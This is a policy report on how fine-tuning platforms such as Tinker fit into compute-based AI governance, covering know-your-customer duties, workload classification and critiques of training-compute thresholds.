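# Fine-tuning services and the governance of AI training: who is visible, what is screened, and whether compute controls still reach the customer

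## How a fine-tuning service works and who stands between the customer and the chips

A fine-tuning service is an online platform that trains a customer's own version of an existing AI model on computers the customer does not manage. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. For example, an investment firm may want a model that sorts financial news by its analysts' standards, and a medical software company may want one that estimates whether a patient will need dialysis. These customers once had to rent or buy specialised chips and hire engineers to run them. They can now open an account, send their data through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and pay by the amount of text processed.

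A leading idea in AI governance is to oversee AI through the machines that train it, on the assumption that the company that owns the machines can find out who is training what. Fine-tuning services complicate this. A fine-tuning platform rents the machines from their owner and its customers train through the platform, so the owner's records list the platform but not its customers.

### What fine-tuning changes in a model

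A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models have tens or hundreds of billions of them. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In supervised fine-tuning the customer supplies inputs together with the outputs it wants. The computer works out how probable the model currently makes the wanted output x and changes the weights θ so as to raise that probability. The quantity it drives down, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability:

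L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(x)]

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method needs no example answers, so it suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one. The product page of *Tinker*, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, gives an example from Mantic, a forecasting company. Mantic took roughly 10,000 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known and rewarded an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) for probability estimates that matched those outcomes. The model's score on unseen questions, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 38.6 to 45.8. A chemistry laboratory at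 Stanford applied the same method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and VentureBeat reports that its accuracy in turning chemical names into formulas rose from 15% to 50%. A vendor and its users chose to publish these results, so they are better evidence of what customers want than of what a typical customer gets.

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Most of the services discussed here therefore rely on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the model has a table of weights W with n rows and n columns, LoRA uses

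W′ = W + BA

in which B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Only B and A change during training. The number r, the rank, is small: the default was 32 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* as it stood in late 2025. For a table of 8,000 by 8,000, W holds 64 million numbers, while B and A together hold 512,000, or 0.8% as many.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, LoRA does about as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and in supervised training on small datasets, but clearly worse on datasets with billions of tokens. As a rough rule, the lab says the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the target outputs have tokens. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025) explains that with LoRA, several teams customising the same model can share one copy of its core parameters, and each needs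 only its own adapter. This sharing makes the service cheap, but it also mixes different customers' work on the same machines.

### Why oversight settled on large training runs

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips, data centres and computation used to train and run it. It is appealing because these inputs are physical. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost and without a trace, whereas advanced chips are scarce, and only a handful of companies design and manufacture them. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and draws power on an industrial scale. One indication of that scale is the agreement Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced with the chip designer Nvidia for at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

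Engineers can also measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the run performs, and they can estimate this figure before the run begins. A legislature can then set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, without defining which models are dangerous. Computation is only a rough measure of capability, but a developer cannot easily hide a run that large from the company that hosts it.

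*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats compute providers, the companies that house the chips, as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It examines whether they could verify customers' identities, classify workloads and record how much computation each customer uses. Its focus is frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The scheme clearly suits those systems, because a single developer fills a cluster for months, running its own workload under its own account. A fine-tuning job is far smaller, and the cloud account it runs on is not in the customer's name.

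### Four arrangements

Customers can obtain a tuned model in four ways, which differ in who holds the weights and who has the contract with the customer.

In one arrangement, a developer tunes its own closed model for customers. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* named OpenAI's fine-tuning endpoints among Tinker's rivals at launch. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described the usual form of such services as "upload your data, we'll post-train your LLM". The developer keeps the weights before and after tuning, so the customer can use the tuned model only through the developer's servers. One company holds the customer's account, the training data, the tuned model and the record of its use.

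Some platforms, including Tinker, tune open-weight models that other companies have published. Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* lists hosted training of open-weight models, billed by the million tokens, and Baseten sells a service whose functions have the same names as Tinker's. These platforms have the customer's account and data during training, but the customer may be able to take the finished weights elsewhere.

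Some clouds resell another company's models. DigitalOcean, for instance, lists Anthropic's Claude models at a price per million tokens, but that listing covers using the models, not tuning them. When a cloud does resell tuning, the customer's contract is with the cloud, and the model's developer may learn only what the cloud tells it about the customer.

The oldest of these arrangements is plain rental of GPUs, the processors on which most AI training runs. The industry calls this kind of service infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning that the customer rents computing and runs its own choice of software on it. Together AI's *Pricing* lists clusters of Nvidia H100 chips on demand at $3.99 per chip per hour. The customer has to do the engineering, which the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* describes as managing distributed training, memory and recovery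 from faults. The cloud provider knows whose account it is and how many hours the machines ran, but ordinarily doesn't look into what the customer ran on them.

The same company can offer more than one arrangement. Together AI sells tuning by the token and chips by the hour on the same price list. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that in November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released its own model through Tinker with closed weights, and planned to publish the weights a week later, after external safety tests. During that week, Tinker was tuning its owner's closed model and other companies' open models through the same API. A rule that sorted companies by type would have trouble with both firms, because the arrangement depends on the job.

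### One job on Tinker

Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The company launched Tinker to a limited group that October, and its *Tinker* notice of December 2025 announced open sign-up with no waiting list. Most tuning services take a dataset and return a model, but Tinker's customers write the training program themselves and run it on an ordinary computer with no GPU. The program calls Tinker whenever it needs heavy computation.

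In a supervised job, the customer's program names a base model and requests a training session, which Tinker assigns to a group of machines. The program converts a batch of examples into tokens and sends them with a call to forward_backward. Tinker's GPUs run the batch through the model, measure the loss and compute the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to make to each trainable number to reduce the loss. The adapter stays the same until the program calls optim_step, which applies the changes. The program repeats both calls for each batch. It can also call sample to read the model's current output and save_state to store a checkpoint from which training can resume.

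Reinforcement fine-tuning uses the same functions in a different order. The program sends prompts, and Tinker's machines generate answers and return them. The customer's code scores the answers and sends both back as a training batch. Tinker then computes the gradients and updates the adapter. The program requests a new snapshot of the model and repeats the process.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says that customers' data and training loop stay under their control. The company could still read the data, because every training batch has to reach Tinker's GPUs, and anyone with the model's tokenizer, which is public for open-weight models, can turn the tokens back into text. The company promises never to train on customer content, but whether it reads that content depends on its terms and practice.

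The customer can keep its reasoning about the data on its own machine. The scoring code in a reinforcement job runs there. A customer may also write its own loss function. If that function runs on the customer's side, the only fields used by it that go to the server are the target tokens and their numerical weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* reference. The platform can therefore hold a complete set of answers and numbers without the rule that connects them. The text will often make plain what the job trains the model to do. A job that rewards correct chemical formulas looks like chemistry, for example, but the batches would not reveal what the customer wants the chemistry for.

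Tinker's customers share machines. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* explains that a pool of machines works in lockstep through a series of clock cycles, and that each cycle may carry calculations for several customers' adapters. It compares the pool to one big training run in which many adapters take turns. When a customer's batches are small or its program pauses, other customers' work fills the gaps. If a machine fails, Tinker moves the work to a healthy one, and the company has twice moved the whole service to newer chips without interrupting it.

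A cloud provider that metered the pool would record one long, steady training workload, equal to the sum of many customers' jobs plus idle capacity. The provider could not tell from that total how large any one job was. Only Tinker has the figures for each customer, which it needs for billing.

When training ends, the customer can download any checkpoint it has saved and run the model anywhere. It can also have the exported files encrypted to keys it holds. This protects the files in storage and transit, but it doesn't hide the weights from Tinker during training, because Tinker's own machines produce them. One customer can also give another an access token to load its checkpoint under a different account, so a model may be started under one account and finished under another.

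### The chain behind one job

The running example in this report is a firm that tunes a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on 100 million tokens (about 75 million words) of its own documents. Together AI has two price tables, which list supervised tuning of that model at $2.03 and $2.24 per million tokens. One pass over the data therefore costs $203 or $224. It takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

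Tinker would no longer accept this exact job because it retired its 70-billion-parameter Llama models in June 2026. At the rates in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, training on the same amount of text would cost about $410 for Qwen3.8-27B and about $74 for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. A department could pay any of these sums without asking its finance director, and none is large enough to draw a supplier's attention by itself.

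The firm is the principal, the person or organisation that a training run is done for and that decides its purpose. The account holder may be the firm itself or a contractor it has hired. The account holder may also have a beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. Between the account holder and the platform there may be a reseller or an application builder, a company that offers tuning inside its own product. Glean, which sells search over companies' internal documents, trained a search model on Tinker and built it into its system. If a company like this tuned a separate model for one of its clients, the platform account would be in the company's name, not the client's.

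The layer below the platform is the cloud. Later evidence suggests that Thinking Machines Lab rents at least some of the hardware for Tinker, although at launch it described the service as running on "our internal clusters". Google Cloud (2026) announced in April an expanded agreement to supply the company with machines built on Nvidia's GB300 chips, and said that the company already used Google's orchestration, database and storage services to help build its models and Tinker. A second cloud, Crusoe, runs models for the company under a contract reported in ServerNews's *Crusoe Signs Agreement with Thinking Machines Lab for $65 Million*. The data centre and the chip supplier are below the cloud. The data centre provides the building, power and cooling, and often belongs to the cloud provider. The chip supplier here is Nvidia, which is also an investor in the platform.

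The table shows what each link can see in the normal course of business. The entries are inferences from how these companies describe their products, and a contract or court order could change several of them.

| Link | Identity of the principal | Training data | Base model | Computation | Finished weights | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal (the firm) | Itself | All of it | Yes | What it paid for | Yes, if it takes delivery | Yes |
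| Account holder (the firm or a contractor) | Yes, if its client is candid | All it uploads | Yes | This job | Yes | Only if it hosts the model |
| Reseller or application builder | Its own customer, who may be a contractor | What passes through its product | Yes | The jobs it places | Usually | Use inside its product |
| Platform | The account's details | The tokens and scores it receives | Yes | This job, exactly | Yes | Only while it serves the model |
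| Cloud | No: its customer is the platform | Not ordinarily | Not ordinarily | The platform's total machine hours | Not ordinarily, though it may store the files | Only as the platform's traffic |
| Data centre | No: its customer is the platform, or the cloud the platform rents from | No | No | Power drawn | No | No |
| Chip supplier | No: it knows who bought the chips | No | No | Chips delivered | No | No |

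If the firm rented GPUs directly, it or its contractor would hold the account with the cloud. A cloud that checked its customers would then be checking the party that brought the data and started the run. When the firm uses a fine-tuning service instead, the same check verifies the identity of Thinking Machines Lab, and even a thorough and accurate check can fail to reach the firm. Google Cloud's announcement names only one customer, although the product Google Cloud supports has many.

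The platform still has the account, the tokens, the name of the base model, the exact computation and the adapter, which is more than a cloud provider would ordinarily know about a tenant renting bare chips. A fine-tuning service therefore makes the content of a training run easier to see, provided that somebody asks the platform. Its weak point is identity, because the platform knows only what its sign-up process collects about the account holder. If the account holder is a contractor or an application builder, the party they act for is at least one more step away.

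The platform may also be unable to see how the customer uses the model after tuning, which depends more on the arrangement than on the platform's diligence. A developer that tunes its own closed model continues to serve it, so it can monitor the customer's use for as long as that use continues. If the firm in the example downloads its adapter and runs the model on its own servers, the platform can't see how the model is used after the download.

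## The case for making intermediaries identify and record their customers

A fine-tuning platform could ask its customers who they are and whom they act for, and a cloud provider could ask the platform the same questions. People who want the law to require this borrow the idea from banking. A bank must identify each customer and its owners, judge the risk it poses, monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the government. These duties, which the industry calls know-your-customer (KYC) checks, help investigators trace money through millions of payments that no agency could monitor by itself.

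*Governing Through the Cloud* explains why AI might need something similar. Governments often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and the companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. Compute providers keep their own records, and each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator could oversee many developers through a few providers. The paper suggests that these providers could act as "a first line of detection". It also argues for keeping records before anything goes wrong, so that investigators can trace a harmful system to whoever built it.

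Another argument is that cloud access is easier to control than exported chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, but once a chip has left the country, the government that approved the export can't recall it or decide what its owner does with it.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, turned this argument into a plan for the United States. When they wrote, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips, but they could still use them over the internet.

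The scheme would cover compute providers with enough chips to train a model above a set threshold. Most of these are cloud companies. Egan and Heim leave open whether to include firms that train on their own machines. If these firms were included, a large technology company would have to keep records on itself.

They define the threshold as a total amount of computation and suggest starting at the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models. Only a handful of models would have qualified. The government would review the threshold regularly, because more efficient algorithms might justify lowering it and better defences might justify raising it. Two months later, in a comment to the US Commerce Department titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) supported an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in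 President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. They estimated that a run of this size would cost at least $350 million on rented chips.

A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, which it already counts for billing. Warnings would go off at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

The checks are demanding. The provider would record the company's legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would also record the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner. The US Treasury defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. The provider would compare all these details with government registries, ask what the computing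 is for, and record each time it granted or refused above-threshold access.

The provider would keep most of these records and report only the customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest possible signs of high risk, including a place on the Entity List (the US register of foreign organisations under export restrictions), owners based in a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models of the day need.

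Egan and Heim also draw warnings from banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules for more than a decade, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Some customers split up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could split a training run among several clouds in the same way. To detect this, Egan and Heim propose that clouds compare customers through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. They add that antitrust law might prevent this unless the government issued guidance or Congress legislated.

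### What a cloud can tell without reading its customers' data

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Egan and six co-authors, widened the plan by giving compute providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it keeps information on who used its machines and how much. These two roles mostly extend what clouds already do. As a verifier, the provider takes a more active part, checking that customers are who they claim to be and that their workloads match their descriptions. As an enforcer, it can slow, suspend or refuse service to a customer that breaks the rules.

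The paper rates record keeping and suspending accounts as highly feasible. It considers security at well-run clouds good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Verification is harder because clouds promise not to look at customers' code and data, so the proposal depends on how much a provider can infer without seeing them.

The size of a workload is the easier part. The provider multiplies the number of chips N by each chip's peak speed P, the share of that speed in use u, and the time t:

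C = N × P × u × t

An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Heim and Egan estimate that 48,000 of them running at 40% of that speed for 60 days would perform 10²⁶ operations. This total is an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have divided the time among several. Counters built into the chips and readings of power use can make the estimate more precise.

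Workload classification means working out what type of job the machines are running. A large training run keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange updates in regular patterns, and little data leaves the cluster. A model that serves the public sends data to many internet addresses, and its load may fall at night. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that, according to six commercial providers, the industry often collects readings like these already to improve its services. Heim and Egan cite Amazon's cloud as a working precedent because it detects cryptocurrency mining, which it restricts, by monitoring the layer of software beneath the customer's own.

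Experimental results are encouraging, but they come from easier conditions than real use. Classifiers trained on a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 AI-chip workloads distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that researchers in this field mostly generated the labelled workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could bring an innocent customer under a regulator's scrutiny. The paper therefore proposes asking customers to declare what they are running, comparing the declaration with the readings, and investigating further when the classification is uncertain.

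A customer could try to disguise a training run by using the chips inefficiently. According to the paper, the expense would deter many, since a frontier run costs tens of millions of dollars even when the chips are used efficiently. The deterrent would be much weaker for someone who rented a few chips to fine-tune a model, because they could more easily afford to double a bill of a few hundred dollars.

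### Duties that follow the customer

Egan and Heim place their duties on whoever provides the chips. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) takes an approach that suits fine-tuning services better. It proposes "KY3C", an obligation to know one's cloud, one's customers and one's content. Developers of designated powerful models would have to know the cloud their models run on, and labels would let the public recognise AI-generated content. In situations such as sensitive uses, "the company that has a direct relationship with a customer" would have to know that customer. Microsoft says this company could be the model's developer, an application provider or a cloud operator.

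If a law followed that wording, Thinking Machines Lab would have to know the firm in the running example if the firm opened its own Tinker account. If the firm bought tuning through another company's product, that company would have to know it instead. The rule would work in all four arrangements for obtaining a tuned model, because someone deals with the customer in each. However, a duty limited to sensitive uses is difficult to apply in practice, because the platform must first learn what each job is for.

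Microsoft sells both cloud computing and AI models, so its support is some evidence that a large provider considers KYC workable. It is weaker evidence that a small platform could afford it. That autumn, Microsoft said in Technology Record (2023) that it would work with customers to apply KY3C through its AI Assurance Program. Egan and Heim welcomed the company's goodwill but wanted outside experts involved so that the industry would not control its own regulator.

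Older research covers what a provider should do after it has accepted a customer. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), Javadi, Cloete and colleagues studied ready-made AI services such as face recognition and translation. They argue that a company selling such a service is more directly involved in what its customers build than a company renting out servers. The seller also profits from offering cheap access at scale, and its reputation suffers if its name appears on a harmful application. It therefore has reasons to look for misuse.

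Javadi and colleagues also start from billing. Providers charge by the transaction, so they already count requests and know which account made them. They could also record the time, size and content of each request and the service's response, then check these records against indicators of misuse. For instance, a very high rate of requests to a face-recognition service might point to surveillance of a whole population. Microsoft already capped the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon would not detect more than 100 faces in one image. Javadi and colleagues stress that an indicator gives a reason to investigate and does not prove misuse.

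They also explain why providers might prefer not to monitor their customers. Customers may refuse monitoring, especially if their work is commercially sensitive, and monitoring may expose the provider to more legal liability. Under a voluntary scheme, a platform that investigates its customers could lose business to one that doesn't, which is an argument for a common legal duty.

### How far the case extends to fine-tuning services

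The compute proposals were designed for very large training runs. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some smaller models raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but they leave such models to other safeguards. They write that monitoring the computing behind every AI model would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful. In their comment to the Commerce Department, they say a good set of indicators should "detect training but not fine-tuning and inference" (inference is the use of a finished model).

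*Governing Through the Cloud* comes closer to covering fine-tuning, which it lists among the stages of AI development that a provider might want to distinguish. It excludes services that offer pre-configured models from its definition of a compute provider, but notes that the four roles could still help if governments wanted to regulate those services. Javadi and colleagues concentrate on ready-made models and say that some of their points may apply to services for building models. The rest of the case for covering fine-tuning platforms is inference from these works.

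The running example takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so one run at the 10²⁶ threshold uses as much compute as roughly 2.4 million such jobs. On Heim and Egan's assumptions about speed, a single H100 could finish the job in about 29 hours. They expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or clearly above it, and the scheme by design does not cover those far below. A threshold low enough to cover the firm would also cover a vast amount of ordinary computing.

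For the cloud provider beneath the platform, the numbers are misleading in the opposite direction. By the same arithmetic, a platform that kept about 8,000 H100s busy for a year would use 10²⁶ operations, even if no customer's job came close to that. A cloud provider that used total consumption as a first filter, as Heim and Egan suggest, would flag the platform. It would check the platform's directors and owners and find an ordinary technology company. Workload classification would correctly identify the workload as training, but only for the pool as a whole.

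Egan and Heim's list of requirements might reach further in one respect, because it would have cloud providers investigate "sublessors" (customers that rent the computing out again) where relevant. A fine-tuning platform arguably fits this description. But the list doesn't specify whether the cloud provider must also identify the platform's own customers, so the inquiry could stop at the platform.

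Pooling would also weaken the other safeguard for small jobs. Heim and Egan want cloud providers to report every six months how much computing they sell to each region, partly to reveal foreign developers who send smaller tasks abroad to free up their own chips. If those developers bought tuning from an American platform, the cloud provider's figures would show an American customer.

The case is more promising if the duties fall on the platform, which sees each job directly and could keep a useful record without guessing from power readings. The platform could also verify details that a cloud provider can't currently check without looking at customers' code or data, such as which model a customer tuned and on what. It could refuse individual jobs as well as close accounts. It would lose control of the model once the customer downloaded the weights, but it would still have the record.

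Egan and Heim's paper offers a template for fine-tuning platforms. Because an earlier executive order had called for identity checks on all rented computing, they suggested light checks for every customer and full investigation only above the frontier threshold. A fine-tuning platform could apply the light checks by confirming who holds the account, asking whether the job is for someone else, and logging the base model, date, amount of computation and any download. It could investigate ownership in depth when it had reason to. If investigators later linked a harmful model to the platform, the log would help them find the account that produced it.

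But several of Egan and Heim's reassurances do not carry over to this version. They expect low costs because very few customers would cross their threshold. They cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, which shows how expensive KYC can become when it applies to an entire industry. A platform earning about $200 from a job can't spend hours confirming the home addresses of the customer's directors, so most of the light tier would have to be automatic.

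The defence against structuring also depends on the size of the job. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a developer hiding a next-generation model would need to divide the work among more than ten providers, which would be hard to arrange and even harder to conceal. A fine-tuning customer doesn't need to divide its job because the job is already small. Oversight of these customers would therefore have to rely on identity instead of the threshold used in the original scheme.

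Bank-style KYC checks would miss a contractor's client, because they trace an account holder's owners and the client doesn't own the contractor. If the firm in the example hired a consultancy to do the tuning, even a perfect beneficial-ownership check would identify only the consultancy's shareholders. The platform would need to ask separately whom the consultancy was working for, and it would often have to trust the answer. Even if the answer were false, the investigators would have a named contractor to question, which the cloud's records would not give them.

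The platform would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking customers who pay it. *Governing Through the Cloud* raises this problem for cloud providers with close financial ties to AI developers, and suggests spot checks, whistleblower schemes and possibly licences for the providers. A developer that tunes its own closed model for customers would need similar supervision, since it profits from both the tuning and the model's later use.

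### Confidentiality

Companies send fine-tuning platforms documents they would not show a competitor, and they may not want the platform to keep files on them for the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts, and it raises the concern that customers will avoid providers in countries with oversight schemes.

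The main proposed safeguard is to collect only high-level information and keep most of it with the provider. The provider would release records in response to a legal demand, or report a customer when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Governments that wanted to follow general trends would get anonymous, aggregate figures. Providers would state in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it.

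These limits would suit a fine-tuning platform. A log of the account holder, the base model and the amount of computation contains none of the customer's text. A law could therefore require platforms to identify customers and keep records without requiring anyone to read training data. Screening the data for harmful content is a separate duty that intrudes more on confidentiality and needs its own justification.

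The paper's other reassurance, about privacy, is less useful for fine-tuning services. According to the paper, reporting on customers in other countries is likely to raise serious privacy problems, but these are simpler to handle when the reporting concentrates on a small number of large companies, because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation typically restrict data about companies less than data about individuals. Fine-tuning services also sell to individual researchers and very small businesses, so their identity records would contain much more personal data. A law that required these records would also need to limit how long platforms keep them and who can see them.

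*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that confidential computing could eventually ease the conflict. This technology runs a job in a sealed part of the chip, which can prove a particular fact, such as whether the customer used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. It would give clouds a kind of verification they lack today, although, according to the paper, nobody has fully validated it in commercial use. A fine-tuning platform could also use it to seal customers' data away from its own staff and software, but the platform would then lose the direct view of each job that makes it a better observer than the cloud. It could verify only the facts that the system was designed to prove.

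## The case that controls on training miss fine-tuning, and the case for placing duties elsewhere

Checking who trains a model is worthwhile only if training largely determines what the model can later do. Some researchers think the amount of computation used in training has become a poor guide to a model's later capabilities. Others defend controls on large training runs but never meant them to cover small fine-tuning jobs. They would place duties on the company that built the base model or on whoever deploys the tuned model. Civil-liberties groups and cloud companies object on more practical grounds, arguing that the burdens of identity checks outweigh their benefits.

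### What a count of operations leaves out

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls compute thresholds, as governments have written them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that better data and training methods keep changing how much capability a given amount of computation produces, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. For example, the language model Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

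These comparisons count parameters, not computation, and a small model can use a great deal of computation if it trains on enough text. They also compare newer models with older ones, so they are good evidence that a threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that computation is uninformative about models built in the same year. Hooker took up the theme again in a later essay, *On the slow death of scaling*, and Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, discusses it alongside the same pairs of models.

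Two of Hooker's other points bear more directly on fine-tuning. Developers often publish a model partway through its development and someone else continues the training, which makes the total number of operations hard to count. The total also doesn't show what the operations were for. Hooker imagines two models with equal totals, only one of which has had safety training. That model is much less risky, but both fall on the same side of any compute threshold. Conversely, a short fine-tuning job can weaken a model's refusals while barely changing its total.

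Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Each year, regulators would examine the 5% to 10% of models that score highest on an index of several risk measures. This would keep up with the technology better, but it depends on developers reporting their models. The firm in the running example would have no reason to report an adapter it keeps on its own servers.

### Measuring what later training adds

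Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure improvements made after a model's main training. They analysed fourteen examples, including fine-tuning on selected data and teaching a model to use a web browser. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training computation that would have had the same effect.

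The calculation starts with a model that takes C operations to train and scores p on a test. With the enhancement, the same model scores p*. The researchers then estimate C′, the computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*. The gain is

CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for that score as multiplying the training computation by five.

Toolformer's improvement came from fine-tuning. It began as a model of about 6 billion parameters, trained with 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the original training. The tuned model then beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training computation, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so on those tests the gain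 from tuning was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. On question answering, it beat a model trained with seven times the computation. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, although it had a translation tool.

The job in the running example is about four times the size of Toolformer's tuning. A customer could therefore get a similar gain from an order too small for any supplier to notice, although the estimate leaves out the labour of designing the training data. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

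The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the papers they relied on may have reported the most flattering tests. Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. A high gain can also mean that extra training does little for a particular test. InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 when human raters judged how well it followed them, and no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single estimate but think the estimates are informative together.

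Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite the same research as Hooker, including the estimated gains of 5 to 20 times, but still defend thresholds. They expect later enhancements to make models more capable without much changing their ranking. Suppose one model used 10²⁴ FLOP in training and another used 10²⁶, and tuning improves each as much as 20 times more training compute would. They now perform like models of 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁷. The larger model is as far ahead as before, so a threshold still identifies the leader. But the smaller one now performs like a model above a 10²⁵ threshold, although its own training used only a tenth of that compute.

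A regulator who wants to know which models lead the field can accept this, but one who thinks that danger begins at a certain level of capability needs a threshold low enough to allow for later improvement. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about an order of magnitude. That would cover a tenfold gain but not the gains of more than twentyfold that Davidson and colleagues found on some narrow tasks, and a malicious customer may want only a narrow skill.

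### When computation moves from training to use

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, raises a problem that a margin of this size would not solve. Newer models can give better answers by doing more computation on each question, for instance by reasoning at greater length. Ord offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in computation at use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training (the main training run):

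effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation per question would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. In the research behind the rule, the multiplier (0.7 here) ranges from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

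Users do not have to pay for this on every question. If an answer normally costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the computation costs $100, which is affordable for a few important questions.

Fine-tuning is relevant because a model must learn to use long reasoning well, and developers teach this through reinforcement learning. In the scenario Ord considers, this training is comparatively small and done only once. Platforms such as Tinker sell reinforcement fine-tuning, so a customer could in principle do some of the training there.

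Ord's own main reservation is that many methods reach a plateau, after which more computation adds nothing. Getting past a plateau takes skilled research, though he thought the leading laboratories were making fast progress. Ord also thinks open-weight models could be less dangerous if strong performance requires heavy computation at use, because whoever downloads one must pay for that computation. Heavy use still runs on chips that a cloud provider could meter, but it spreads across data centres more easily than training does.

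He considers two ways to fix the thresholds. The first would count the computation a model uses when it runs, which would make its legal status depend on what each user did with it. The second would add a lower threshold for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of computation when they run. Under that threshold, a customer's tuning job could move a model from exempt to covered, and the platform might be the only company besides the customer that knew.

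More recent work accepts much of this criticism without giving up thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging position that thresholds remain useful for an initial sorting of models but need to be combined with controls on use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates Hooker's argument and adds that developers can obtain similar capabilities with much less computation by reusing existing models or training new ones to imitate them.

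### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call computation "a very crude proxy" for risk because the two are connected through a series of imperfect links. More computation tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring more risk. They value computation because it is easy to measure early. They would use it to choose which models to examine and then base most safety requirements on the results.

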